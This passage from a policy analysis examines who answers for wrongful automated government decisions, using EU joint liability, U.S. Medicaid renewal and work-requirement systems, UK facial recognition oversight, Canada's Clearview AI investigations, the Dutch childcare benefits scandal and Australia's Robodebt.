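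In *Haim* (2000), an Italian dentist sought lost earnings from a German public body that had refused to register him to treat patients in the public insurance scheme. The Court held that EU law allows such a body to be liable in addition to the state.

These rulings guarantee that somebody will be liable, but the person harmed may still have to find the right defendant under national law. The rulings apply only to breaches of EU law. If the care worker's country were in the EU and the program ignored wages from other member states, *Konle* could help her. National law alone would probably cover an error about paydays.

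Neither international nor EU law fixes how a country should divide the cost of a breach among its governments. Germany's constitution generally assigns that cost to whichever level was responsible. When the EU demands repayment of misspent money and more than one state is affected, the constitution sets fixed shares: the federal government pays 15%, all the states together pay 35%, and the states that caused the problem pay the other 50%. Fixed shares are rough, but they spare the governments a dispute over each case.

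### Objections to joint liability

Claimants will tend to sue the body with the most money, which may end up paying for another's mistake. In *Kočner*, Europol had to pay although nobody had established that it leaked the messages. To shift the cost to Slovakia, Europol would have to take the dispute to its Management Board, which decides by a two-thirds majority and consists mostly of member state representatives. Kočner won 2,000 euros, which would hardly justify the effort. The body the victim sued will therefore often bear small awards itself, and a careless partner may learn nothing. This is a real drawback of the rule, but the alternative is to leave the loss with the victim, who had no control over either agency.

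A larger worry is that governments may stop working together. A ministry that could owe the full cost of a town's mistakes might refuse to share data, or might demand control over how the town works. De Coninck writes in *Is Europol's Joint and Several Liability Regime Transforming Responsibility* that collaboration between EU agencies and member states has been growing, but that does not show how they will react if damages awards become large or frequent.

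Agencies withhold evidence even without joint liability. Greek police refused to share their internal report on the Syrian family's complaint with Frontex's own rights officer, and the Court found that Frontex had not cooperated voluntarily in Hamoudi's case. Joint liability could make this better or worse, because a body that has paid the full sum has a reason to uncover the other's mistakes, but before the judgment both may prefer to say little.

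Joint liability also leaves claimants with much to prove. Kočner asked for 100,000 euros, half of it over a Europol report linking his name to "mafia lists". That half failed because the event he complained of had happened before Europol wrote the report. After three and a half years in court, he also had to pay his own legal costs, as FRA's *CJEU Case C-755/21 P / Judgment* (2024) records. Courthouse News reported that the General Court later rejected claims against Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, over an investigation that Belgium, France and the Netherlands had set up. The judges said shared responsibility arises only in narrow circumstances and does not make the agencies guarantors of national investigations.

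The same limits would apply to most automated decisions. The care worker would not have to find out whether the ministry or the region was more to blame, but she would still need to show that the refusal was unlawful and what she lost because of it. In the United States, where federal courts generally cannot make a state pay for past losses, the rule would often leave her fewer bodies to claim against.

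When the ministry pays, the region has a financial reason to repair the program only if the ministry claims the region's share. If 200 of the region's wrongly refused claimants each recover 1,000 euros from the ministry, the ministry could claim 140,000 euros from the region. That might be more than it would cost to change the program to average several months.

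## Conditions attached to national funding

Joint liability determines who pays after a court has found a wrong. A national government that funds another government's software can act earlier, without a court, by continuing to pay only if the software treats people correctly. This requires a funding condition and a way to check whether the other government meets it.

In the invented housing allowance, the ministry could fund the region's program on condition that the program averages the income of people paid every four weeks. The ministry could also recalculate a sample of the region's refusals each year. If it found the October error, it could demand a repair plan with a deadline and withhold part of the next payment if the region missed it. The care worker would not have to sue anyone or know who owned the program. But someone at the ministry would have to think of checking four-weekly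 pay, and withholding money might leave the region with less to spend on other people's rent.

### The federal share of a state's system

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, pays 90% of what a state spends on designing, developing and installing a Medicaid eligibility system and 75% of the cost of operating it. Tsai (2024), who then directed the agency's Medicaid centre, reminded states of both rates in *State Compliance with Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements by December 31, 2026*. A state that spent $20 million on rebuilding its system and $40 million a year on running it would pay $2 million of the rebuilding cost and $10 million a year of the running cost.

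Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *FFP for design, development, installation or enhancement*, a state gets the 90% rate only if CMS approves its plan before the state spends the money and judges that the system is likely to make Medicaid's administration more efficient, economical and effective. But a plan seldom shows how the finished software will treat a particular family.

CMS can also withhold its share of the cost of medical care from a state that breaks federal rules. This is a much larger sum, but the threat is hard to believe because patients would probably suffer before any official did. The Supreme Court limited such threats in 2012, holding that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid by threatening all their existing Medicaid money. A useful penalty has to be large enough to worry a state but small enough that the funder might impose it.

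### Judging households instead of individuals

During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra Medicaid money in return for pausing removals from the programme. Enrolment grew from about 63.8 million in February 2020 to 86.2 million in February 2023, according to *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. When the pause ended in April 2023, states had to check whether each person still qualified.

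Federal rules require a state to first check the data it already holds, such as wage records, and to ask for paperwork only if those data aren't enough to decide eligibility. The state must do this for each person separately, but in many states rule-based software did it for the whole household at once.

Suppose a mother and her six-year-old son have an income of twice the federal poverty level. In most states, the income limit for coverage is no more than 133% of that level for an adult like her, while the median limit for children is 255%. Wage records would be enough to renew the boy's coverage, but the software cannot renew the mother's automatically, so it sends the household a form covering both of them. She assumes she now earns too much and throws the form away, and the software ends coverage for both.

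On 30 August 2023 CMS wrote to every state about this fault. The letter, CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), gave states two weeks to report whether their systems had it. (CHIP is a related insurance programme for children.) A state that did had to:

1. stop removing the people at risk over missing paperwork;
2. restore coverage to everyone it had wrongly removed, back to the date it ended, without asking them to prove that they qualified;
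3. repair its software and procedures;
4. protect people in the meantime, for example by having staff check households by hand or by postponing renewals for up to 12 months.

If a state could not quickly tell which members of a household it had wrongly removed, it had to restore all of them.

Three weeks after the letter, Maryland Matters' *Federal officials warn of inappropriate Medicaid terminations* (2023) reported that Maryland had temporarily stopped removing people from Medicaid over paperwork and had restored coverage to 5,153 children. By then 30 states had reported the fault, and CMS expected nearly 500,000 people to regain coverage, according to its *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023).

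Those early figures were slightly high. GAO later counted 29 states and roughly 420,000 people. One of the 29 corrected the problem before anyone lost coverage. CMS officials told the auditors that the other 28 had restored everyone by January 2024, no more than five months after the letter. A person removed in the first weeks of the renewals could still have gone without coverage for about nine months. Fifteen states had fewer than 5,000 people to restore, and two had more than 50,000 each.

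### Why the states complied

CMS could point to one sentence of federal regulation that applied in every state. States may set different income limits, but none may refuse to renew a child's coverage because a parent did not return a form. Illinois officials told GAO that the state had programmed its system to check households because they had not read the federal guidance as requiring a separate check for each person. After CMS stated the rule plainly, little remained in dispute.

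State officials could also check for the fault easily, by searching their records for households in which someone had lost coverage over paperwork even though the data showed that person qualified. They did not have to establish whether a contractor or a civil servant had misread the rule. The Tennessee class action, by comparison, took more than four years to reach a ruling.

Congress also made states' temporary extra funding from April to December 2023 depend on their following the federal renewal rules. This funding added 2.5 percentage points to the federal share from July to September and 1.5 points from October to December. A state with $2.5 billion of eligible spending in each quarter therefore risked losing $62.5 million and then $37.5 million, or $100 million in all. Restoring people's coverage would cost far less. Covering 5,000 people for six extra months at $300 a month each would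 cost $9 million, and the federal government would pay at least half. It would also pay 90% of the cost of approved software repairs.

CMS did not have to carry out the threat. It made 15 of the states pause removals, but it generally did not demand formal correction plans. By April 2024 only Nevada had lost federal money under the new enforcement powers, and that was for reporting incomplete call-centre data. Officials described the work as a partnership, so some states might have complied without the threat. The episode is good evidence that the package as a whole worked, but not of how much of the effect came from the money.

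### What the correction missed

CMS relied on states to examine themselves. *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2023) reports that Florida and Texas both attested that they were assessing people individually. It says Texas was missing from the national total because it had the bigger problem of renewing hardly anyone automatically. Texas had already removed between 500,000 and 750,000 children, but this is not a count of errors because some of them no longer qualified.

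After outside groups raised concerns, CMS found that other system errors had removed about 100,000 eligible people in Texas from coverage. The software had removed some people without processing the forms they had returned, and had miscalculated how long some new mothers should stay covered. A letter about household checks would not have uncovered either error.

The federal agency, CMS, also had to answer for its own oversight. GAO found that CMS had not detected some of the states' long-standing breaches, although it had been paying for the systems. GAO recommended that CMS write down and adopt the methods it had learned in 2023. According to the web page for GAO's *Medicaid* (2024), GAO closed that recommendation as implemented in January 2026 because CMS had issued guidance and kept collecting data on renewals.

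Restoring coverage did not repair the software, and in April 2024 some states were still doing the individual checks by hand. Other faults were harder to correct. In 23 states, the systems could not automatically renew people who qualified through age or disability, often because their files were in older databases not linked to the necessary financial records.

The special funding condition ended in December 2023, and the new enforcement powers covered only breaches up to June 2024. In September 2024 Tsai gave every state until the end of that year to assess itself against the renewal rules and submit a plan, and until 31 December 2026 to comply fully. CMS would continue not to enforce the rules against states with known faults if they took part in this process. It had found many of those faults in March 2023, so it was allowing almost four years to fix them, whereas states had restored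 coverage to the 420,000 people within five months. The difference is partly technical, since restoring coverage is much easier than replacing an old database, but CMS had also lost the penalty it could most plausibly use.

### Errors that cost a state money

The temporary condition was unusual because it made wrongful removals expensive. Most federal checks look for money that a state should not have paid.

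Every three years, reviewers for Medicaid's Payment Error Rate Measurement sample each state's payments and check whether they were proper. A payment can count as an error because the file lacks a document, even if the patient qualified. The federal government can reclaim money when a state's eligibility errors exceed 3%, and the 2025 law narrows its power to waive this from October 2029. Like Michigan's single audits, the review doesn't count wrongful refusals, because they leave no payment to sample.

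Another programme, Medicaid Eligibility Quality Control, does check for wrongful refusals. In the years between payment reviews, each state examines a sample of its own decisions, including refusals and terminations, and has to correct the causes of any errors. Wrongful refusals do not count towards the 3% limit.

Food aid has a similar pair of measures. The payment error rate covers households that receive benefits and counts both overpayments and underpayments. In the 2024 fiscal year the national rate was 10.93%, including 9.26 points from overpayments. The case and procedural error rate covers households that a state refused or cut off.

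The payment error rate is the only measure for which the 2025 law charges states large sums. The federal government has always paid the full cost of food benefits. From October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6% or more is due to pay 5% of the cost if its rate is below 8%, 10% if it is between 8% and 10%, and 15% above that. A state that issues $2 billion of benefits a year would owe $200 million at an error rate of 8.1% and $100 million at 7.9%.

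| Check | Does it count wrongful refusals? | What can a bad result cost the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid payment errors | No | Federal money, if eligibility errors exceed 3% |
| Medicaid quality control | Yes | Work on correcting the causes |
| Food aid payment errors | No, though it counts underpayments | Up to 15% of the cost of benefits from October 2027 |
| Food aid case and procedural errors | Yes | No share of the cost of benefits |
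| The 2023 renewal condition | Yes, for the fault in question | The temporary extra federal money |

A state with a payment error rate just above 8% could lower it by training caseworkers, which would help everybody, or by demanding more documents from people with irregular pay, whose benefits are the hardest to calculate. If the extra demands drove away 1,000 eligible households that would have received $200 a month each, those households would lose a total of $2.4 million a year, and the loss would not appear in the payment error rate. The care worker in the invented case has irregular pay, so an official who approved her could get the amount slightly wrong. That would count as an error, but refusing her would not.

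States have not yet had to pay under this rule, so its effect on refusals is still a prediction. Penalising overpayment is reasonable because taxpayers lose money and errors can hide fraud. In 2023 CMS also found that a system defect in California had kept about 175,000 people enrolled who should have left. But a state can improve its score by making more errors of the kinds the score doesn't count. Systems such as Michigan's Bridges handle both food aid and Medicaid, so stricter document checks for one programme could also affect people in the other.

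### New software for the work requirement

States must start checking by 1 January 2027 whether many Medicaid enrollees aged 19 to 64 are working, according to *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), the June rule in which CMS sets out the details. A person generally needs 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, or at least half-time study. Earning $580 a month, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, also counts.

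The basic test is a fixed rule that compares hours or income with a threshold, and it could fail in the same way as the hypothetical housing program. Someone paid $560 every four weeks earns $7,280 a year, or about $607 a month, which meets the threshold on average. If the software looked at single calendar months, it would count only $560 in eleven months out of twelve, which is below the threshold.

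The Medicaid work rule could affect roughly 18.5 million adults, according to *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026). When the federal government issued the rule, seven months before the deadline, states had already committed tens of millions of dollars to contractors for system changes, and the companies had written software based on unfinished rules. Kinda Serafi, a partner at the consulting and legal firm Manatt Health, called the rule a "significant policy pivot" from what states were expecting.

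Congress had exempted people who are "medically frail" or have a serious or complex condition, but CMS's rule added that the condition must significantly impair them. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued, and a federal judge in Boston struck down that requirement as unlawful on 29 October 2026, according to LeadingAge (2026), an association of providers of services for older people. So the governments that receive the money can also hold the funder to account. But HIVMA's *Medicaid work requirements* (2026), a guide from an association of HIV doctors, warns that some states may still apply the stricter test because they had prepared for it, and that the federal government may appeal.

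Many agencies were already behind on their ordinary work. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026) reports that in the median state, 21.9% of applicants whose cases the state processed in early 2026 had waited more than 30 days, up from 17.8% a year earlier. In North Dakota the figure was 69.3%. From January, states must also renew people covered by the work requirement every six months, so a fault in the renewal software could remove the same person twice in a year. Anyone who drops an appeal and reapplies will be able to claim only one month of past medical bills.

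Nebraska started early, in May 2026. Among people subject to the rule who were due for renewal in July and August, more than nine in ten qualified. Of the 533 people the state refused, only 43 had failed to meet the requirement, and most of the others had not shown that they were working or exempt, according to ABC News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026). The figures don't show how many of them were working, and a payment-error review wouldn't either.

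### The grace period

On 13 November 2026 CMS offered states a "hold harmless" period until 30 June 2027. A state that accepts must still check whether people meet the work requirement, but it will not deny or end anyone's coverage just for failing it. CMS urged states to use the time to test how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting information.

The period gives states a chance to find mistakes before they hurt anyone. To use it well, a state would have to contact a sample of the people its software would have removed and find out how many were working or exempt. If it only counts the people the software rejects, it won't learn how many of those rejections are wrong.

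The offer is voluntary and covers only the work requirement, so a state can still remove someone from Medicaid over an ordinary renewal form. States have until 11 December to tell CMS they will use it. Casolo (2026) counted four that planned to, including California and Connecticut, in *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*. Democrats, who take control of both chambers of Congress in January, want to roll the requirement back, so some states may be rebuilding their software for a rule that will change again.

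### Standards for vendors

The companies that build these systems have contracts with the states, not with CMS. In October 2025 four senators opened an inquiry into Deloitte, General Dynamics Information Technology, Gainwell Technologies and Conduent. They told Deloitte in a letter that it was responsible for building systems that let people get their health care (Senate Finance Committee, 2025). Deloitte says the systems belong to the states.

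A year later, three Democratic senators called on CMS to set tougher standards for the contractors (Liss and Pradhan, 2026, *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems*). They could not require this because their party was in the minority. So far, the companies have decided for themselves what help to offer. In February 2026, CMS told states that technology companies supporting their eligibility systems had pledged more than $600 million in free or discounted products and services for the work requirement. Discounts reduce the price of the software but do not make the companies responsible for its mistakes.

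CMS could enforce such standards through its approval of state plans. It could withhold the 90% share for any contract that lacked certain terms, and no state could easily afford to lose that money. The table shows who would be answerable for a wrong refusal under this arrangement and the others.

| Arrangement | Who answers to the person refused | Who answers to CMS, and for what |
|---|---|---|
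| Ordinary system funding | The state, if the person appeals | The state, for following the plan that CMS approved |
| The 2023 renewal condition | The state, which had to restore coverage without an appeal | The state, for finding and correcting the fault by a set date |
| Work requirement in force | The state, if the person appeals, even where a federal rule or a contractor caused the error | The state, for running the checks and for improper payments |
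| Grace period | The state, though failing the work requirement alone costs nobody their coverage | The state, for running the checks |
| Tougher vendor standards | The state, if the person appeals | The state, for its choice of contract, while the company answers to the state |

In every row of the table, the state answers to the person, but nobody has to answer to her for a mistake in the federal rule. She would have to challenge the rule in court, as the 25 states did.

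Vendor standards could also give states and companies a new excuse. If a company met the federal standard and its software still refused eligible people, the state could say it had hired an approved company, and the company could say it had met the standard. The contract would need to specify who pays for repairs, so that a state does not have to buy extra hours for them, as Colorado did. CMS could require companies to fix their own mistakes for free, and could refuse to pay its 90% share of any invoice that broke the rule.

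## Inspectors, regulators and public inquiries

Inspectors, data regulators and public inquiries can start an investigation without a claimant, which a court cannot do. They can also look for faults that nobody predicted, whereas a funder can enforce only the conditions it attached to its funding.

Suppose an inspector investigated the decision to refuse the care worker an allowance in the invented case. She would need access to all three governments, because the town's files would show only that a caseworker followed the result on her screen. She would also need the power to demand documents, since the region might not volunteer the program's specification. If she could order a stop, the program would not refuse more people during the repair. If she could award a remedy, the care worker would get her allowance without going to court. Real bodies usually have only some of these four powers.

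### The police inspectorate's report

Ministers asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to report on face searches, partly to learn whether the software's bias had affected anyone. The report, published in November 2026, covers police forces and the National Crime Agency, which pursues serious and organised crime.

Forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, according to CaraComp's summary of the report. Since 74% returned at least one possible match, officers had about 215,000 sets of results to check. The inspectors found that in some cases officers placed "excessive reliance" on possible matches and did too little to test them. This weakens the Home Office's defence that people check every match, but "some cases" doesn't tell us how often this happened, so the checks may still work most of the time.

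Other work by the inspectorate suggests that the checks are often weak. By September 2026 it had rated 13 forces on how well they investigate crime of any kind, finding four adequate, seven in need of improvement and two inadequate (*HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations*, Police Professional, 2026). A force that struggles with ordinary investigations is unlikely to check carefully every suspect a computer suggests.

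The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, and that police do not always record their use of the software. If officers questioned a man because of a false match, for example, and the case file mentioned only "information received", an inspector reading it later could not tell that a face search had led the police to him. CaraComp's summary gives no number of people wrongly investigated, and the gaps in the records would make one hard to produce. For older searches, it may no longer be possible to answer the question that ministers asked.

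The inspectorate's legal role is to assess forces, report on them and make recommendations, according to HMICFRS's *Policing inspection programme and framework 2025–29* (2025). Inspectors can demand documents and enter police premises. Local police commissioners must publish a response to each report within 56 days, but neither they nor chief constables have to follow its recommendations. Inspectors cannot order a force to stop searching or to compensate anyone.

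The police inspectorate examines the forces that search the national database, but not the Home Office, which chose and bought the algorithm. Police Scotland searches the same database but has a separate inspectorate. A joint review published by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that Police Scotland had no policy of its own on these searches, though its staff knew of the Home Office's technical guidance.

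The inspectorate's criticism carries some extra weight because the same body had earlier urged forces to use face searches more. But that earlier advice also suggests how much an inspector depends on what others tell it.

### The data regulator's audits

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has broader powers. It can demand documents from the Home Office as well as from any police force, order an organisation to stop using personal data unlawfully, and impose fines. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop scanning employees' faces and fingerprints to record their attendance.

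The ICO has mostly used audits with the police. It began with South Wales and Gwent in 2025 and then audited other forces, including Essex, Leicestershire and West Yorkshire, according to its *AI and biometrics strategy update March 2026* (2026). Essex had paused its live cameras before the auditors arrived because it had found risks of inaccuracy and bias, as the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes. This may be a benefit of audits that counting recommendations misses, since a force that expects an audit has a reason to look for its own faults.

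The ICO published its overall findings on 18 August 2026. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that it made 107 recommendations across five forces, which accepted all of them at least partly. The auditors wanted clearer senior responsibility, better training, records of where images came from and who received them, and accuracy checks. The inspectorate found similar faults three months later. Two bodies working under different laws are less likely to have made the same mistake, so the problems with records are probably widespread.

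Police forces complied better when they used live facial recognition cameras than when they searched stored photographs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Live cameras attract most of the protests, but only 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used them as of March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's research office on science and technology. Forces across the UK search stored photographs, so the practice with weaker compliance is also more common.

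Someone who fears that a search misidentified her would learn little from the audits. The published summary of the South Wales and Gwent audit gave each recommendation's priority and whether it concerned live or stored images, but no specifics, as Computer Weekly noted. A local police commissioner could not use it to ask her chief constable whether he had made a particular change. The word "partially" also leaves unclear which recommendations a force resisted.

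The ICO's wide powers did not help it find the bias in the national software, because nobody had told it to look. Once it learned of the bias, it pressed the Home Office for "urgent clarity", Quinn reported for the technology site Digit. The ICO also cannot award compensation. To seek it, someone harmed by unlawful use of her photograph has to go to court and show that a search caused the harm.

### One watchdog for police technology

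In November 2026 the government proposed to merge some of this oversight. The existing overseers include the ICO, the inspectorate, the Forensic Science Regulator and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. The biometrics half of the commissioner's job had been vacant for almost a year when William Webster, an academic at the University of Stirling, took over both halves in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. There was therefore no permanent biometrics commissioner for much of the time that the Home Office kept the test results to itself.

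The new watchdog would take over and expand the existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The law would cover other public bodies as well as the police. Ministers would write a binding code of practice in consultation with the watchdog. The Home Office announced that, in extreme cases, the watchdog could take enforcement action that might end in a court injunction against a force.

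An injunction gives a police force a hearing before it loses a tool, but it is slow. It works better against a force that breaks the rules than against a fault in software that every force uses. In 2024 the problem came from a national algorithm and from a threshold that police chiefs lowered again after forces complained. If this happened again, the watchdog would need power over the Home Office and the police chiefs' council, or it would have to take dozens of forces to court one by one. The announcement does not mention compensation or a duty to look for people whom the software misidentified.

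Webster welcomed the plan and said that a single body should help with a "cluttered regulatory landscape". But the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) also lists questions the government has left open. He asks which safeguards Parliament will put in the Act and which will appear only in the code, who will decide whether a particular use of the technology is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise.

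His question about the Act and the code resembles the dispute over Poland's profiling tool, in which the constitutional court objected that a minister could set the data rules without parliament. A later government can usually change a code more easily than an Act, so if the watchdog's right to see the threshold appeared only in the code, ministers could remove it with much less debate.

The technology is also likely to change before the law does. The Home Office expects forces to begin using its new search algorithm in 2027, but the Police Reform Bill, which is to create the watchdog, had not reached Parliament when Webster wrote.

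### Canada's investigations of Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social media, and its machine-learning software lets police search them by face. Canada has a federal privacy commissioner, who oversees federal bodies and many companies. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have their own commissioners and privacy laws for companies. In February 2020 the four offices opened a joint investigation, in which they shared the evidence and each applied its own law.

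A year later the commissioners reported that Clearview had collected images of people in Canada without consent and for an inappropriate purpose. Police and other organisations in Canada had opened 48 Clearview accounts. The company had left the Canadian market in July 2020, during the investigation. The commissioners recommended that it stay out, stop collecting images of people in Canada, and delete the ones it had. Clearview refused, arguing that Canadian law did not apply to it and that the photographs were public.

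The four offices agreed on the facts, but when Clearview refused to comply, only three could order it to do so. The commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta each issued an order in December 2021. The federal commissioner had no power to issue orders under the privacy law for companies and would have had to ask a court for one. Ontario had no comparable provincial law, so people in Toronto had the same finding in their favour as people in Vancouver but no order to enforce it.

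Clearview challenged the orders in court, saying that it could not tell which faces belonged to people in British Columbia. The province's commissioner pointed out that Clearview had taken steps to filter out photographs from Illinois during a lawsuit there. The British Columbia Supreme Court upheld the commissioner's order in December 2024, three years after it was issued. In May 2025 an Alberta judge accepted that the province's law applied to Clearview, but found that the law's limits on the use of public information restricted free expression too much.

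Even a valid order is hard to enforce against a company with no office in the country. British Columbia required Clearview to make its "best efforts" to delete the images, and an outsider could hardly check whether it had. The ICO, Britain's data regulator, has had similar trouble with the company, which it says scraped billions of facial images without consent (ICO, 2026). In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023, and a higher tribunal revived the case in 2025.

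The joint investigation concerned Clearview. Only the federal commissioner, Daniel Therrien, could investigate the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, which had paid for the company's service. The RCMP first told his office that it was not using Clearview and later admitted that it was.

In June 2021 Therrien reported that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act, the law on personal data held by federal bodies. He reasoned that a federal body may not collect personal information from a company that gathered it unlawfully. The RCMP had said publicly that it used Clearview's tool mainly to identify children in images of sexual abuse. Of the hundreds of searches in Clearview's records, about 6% appeared to be connected with identifying those children, and the RCMP could not account for about 85%.

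The RCMP disputed the legal finding, saying that the Privacy Act placed no duty on it to check how a private company had obtained its data. It nevertheless agreed to assess new technologies before using them and to train its staff. Therrien could not have ordered these changes, and he could not have taken the dispute to court because the Act lets courts review a refusal to give people their own records but not unlawful collection. The police stopped using Clearview because the company had left Canada, and the reforms depended on the RCMP's agreement. A bill that would have let the federal commissioner issue orders to companies, but not to the RCMP, lapsed in January 2025.

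Joint investigation solved one part of the many-hands problem, because Clearview could not give each of the four commissioners a different account. But each commissioner's power over the company still depended on where the affected person lived.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, and parents cover the rest. The national tax authority decides each claim and pays in advance. For more than a decade, until 2019, it often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small error. For example, if childcare cost 15,000 euros, a mother might receive 13,500 and have to pay 1,500 herself. If she could prove she had paid only 1,300 of her share, the authority could demand all 13,500 back.

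Staff also cut off whole groups of parents who used a childcare agency suspected of fraud. They refused payment plans to parents they labelled as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Tens of thousands of families fell into debt, and some lost their jobs or homes.

From 2013 the tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications by risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The repayment rule came from officials' and judges' reading of the law, so an unbiased model would still have led to ruinous repayment demands, though on different families.

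An ombudsman, a regulator and parliament investigated at different times and with different powers. The national ombudsman reported in August 2017 on 232 families whose benefits the tax authority had stopped. He recommended an apology and compensation but could not require either, and most of the families waited years. In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The following year it imposed a fine of 2.75 million euros, which one part of the state paid to another, and the parents received none of it.

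Parliament appointed a committee that could demand documents and question witnesses under oath. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, the committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority and successive ministers, as well as parliament for passing the harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding it for years. The highest administrative court did not abandon its all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

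In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament saw the memo only in October 2020. The tax authority had therefore known about the problem for three and a half years and could have acted on it. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensation.

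Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. His party won, and he led the next government. This matches Thompson's observation that leaders who take responsibility often suffer few consequences. Also in January 2021, public prosecutors decided that they could not prosecute the tax authority because it was part of the state. Under the Dutch rule that Bovens described in 2005, a municipality would have had less protection from prosecution.

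A second parliamentary inquiry, whose wider remit included other benefits, reported in February 2024. It found that parliament, government and the courts had all failed to protect people from harsh anti-fraud policies, and warned that something similar could happen again.

### National money and municipal help

The parliamentary committee could not award compensation, but within a week of its report the government promised every recognised victim at least 30,000 euros, regardless of how much they had lost. A flat payment lets victims receive money without first arguing over their individual losses, though it overpays someone who lost 2,000 euros and is only a first instalment for someone who lost a house.

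A national recovery agency decides who counts as a victim. Nearly 69,000 parents applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the agency had recognised more than 40,000 of them. Flat payments of 30,000 euros to 40,000 parents come to 1.2 billion euros. The expected total cost rose from about half a billion euros in early 2020 to more than 5 billion by 2022, because the state also forgives public debts, pays off overdue private ones, compensates children and awards further damages to people who can show larger losses.

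Those larger claims have taken the longest because officials have to reconstruct what a family earned, owed and lost up to 15 years earlier, often from incomplete files. In January 2025 a committee under Chris van Dam, who had also chaired the first parliamentary committee, advised the government to simplify and speed up the process.

Municipalities provide the other half of the remedy. The law requires them to offer recognised parents help with money, housing, work, family life and health, and the national government reimburses the municipalities. This division makes sense because municipalities, unlike the tax authority, know which debt counsellors have time and which flats are empty. Since each municipality decides what help to offer, two parents with the same losses may receive different support.

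Under this arrangement, a parent also has to deal with at least two governments. If she needs the 30,000 euros to clear her rent arrears, her municipality can talk to her landlord but has no power to hurry the national agency, which pays the money but cannot find her another home. Some parents also had reason to distrust the municipal staff sent to help them, because municipalities are responsible for youth care. Statistics Netherlands at first counted 1,115 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed outside their homes between 2015 and 2020. The count does not show that the benefit debts caused these placements, and it rose as the agency recognised more parents.

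The Dutch scandal therefore doesn't fit the pattern of the invented housing case. One national body made the decisions, held the records and could have stopped making them. Municipalities did much of the repair work, though they carried little of the blame. National and municipal bodies did share SyRI, a fraud-detection system, but the court that ended it never had to organise compensation.

### Robodebt

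Australia's Robodebt scheme is a closer test of whether levels of government matter, because it involved no state or local government. The federal Department of Human Services ran it, the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law, and the federal tax office supplied the data.

The program was rule-based. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while she claimed benefits for the other 16. The program would average her A$16,000 over the year, to about A$615 a fortnight, and calculate that she had been overpaid. She could disprove this only by finding payslips that might be several years old.

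Between 2015 and November 2019 the government claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from roughly 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Several bodies had a chance to stop the scheme. The ombudsman examined it in 2017 and recommended improvements, but did not find it unlawful. In the same year Terry Carney, a member of the federal appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change the scheme. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that stage of review, other people with the same kind of debt did not know about the rulings. The government did not concede until November 2019, in a Federal Court test case.

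A royal commission, which can compel witnesses and documents, began work in 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. She reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was neither fair nor legal. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would be unlawful. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about it, which he denies. She also found that the two departments had misled the ombudsman. She sent the names of some individuals to other authorities in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the body that oversees the civil service found that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct.

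The commission could not award money. Holmes advised against a new compensation scheme, partly because people's circumstances differed so much, and thought the money would be better spent on raising benefits. The remedies came through a class action. The government refunded what it had collected and agreed to pay another A$112 million, in a settlement a judge approved in 2021. The additional payment worked out to a few hundred dollars each for several hundred thousand people.

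### Is division between governments the cause?

| Body | Whom it can examine | Can it demand documents? | Can it order a stop? | Can it award a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK police inspectorate | Forces and some national agencies | Yes | No | No |
| UK data regulator | National and local bodies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planned UK watchdog | Police and other public bodies | Not yet clear | Through a court | None announced |
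| Canada's federal commissioner | Federal bodies and many companies | Yes | No | No |
| Commissioners in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta | Companies and public bodies in the province | Yes | Yes | No |
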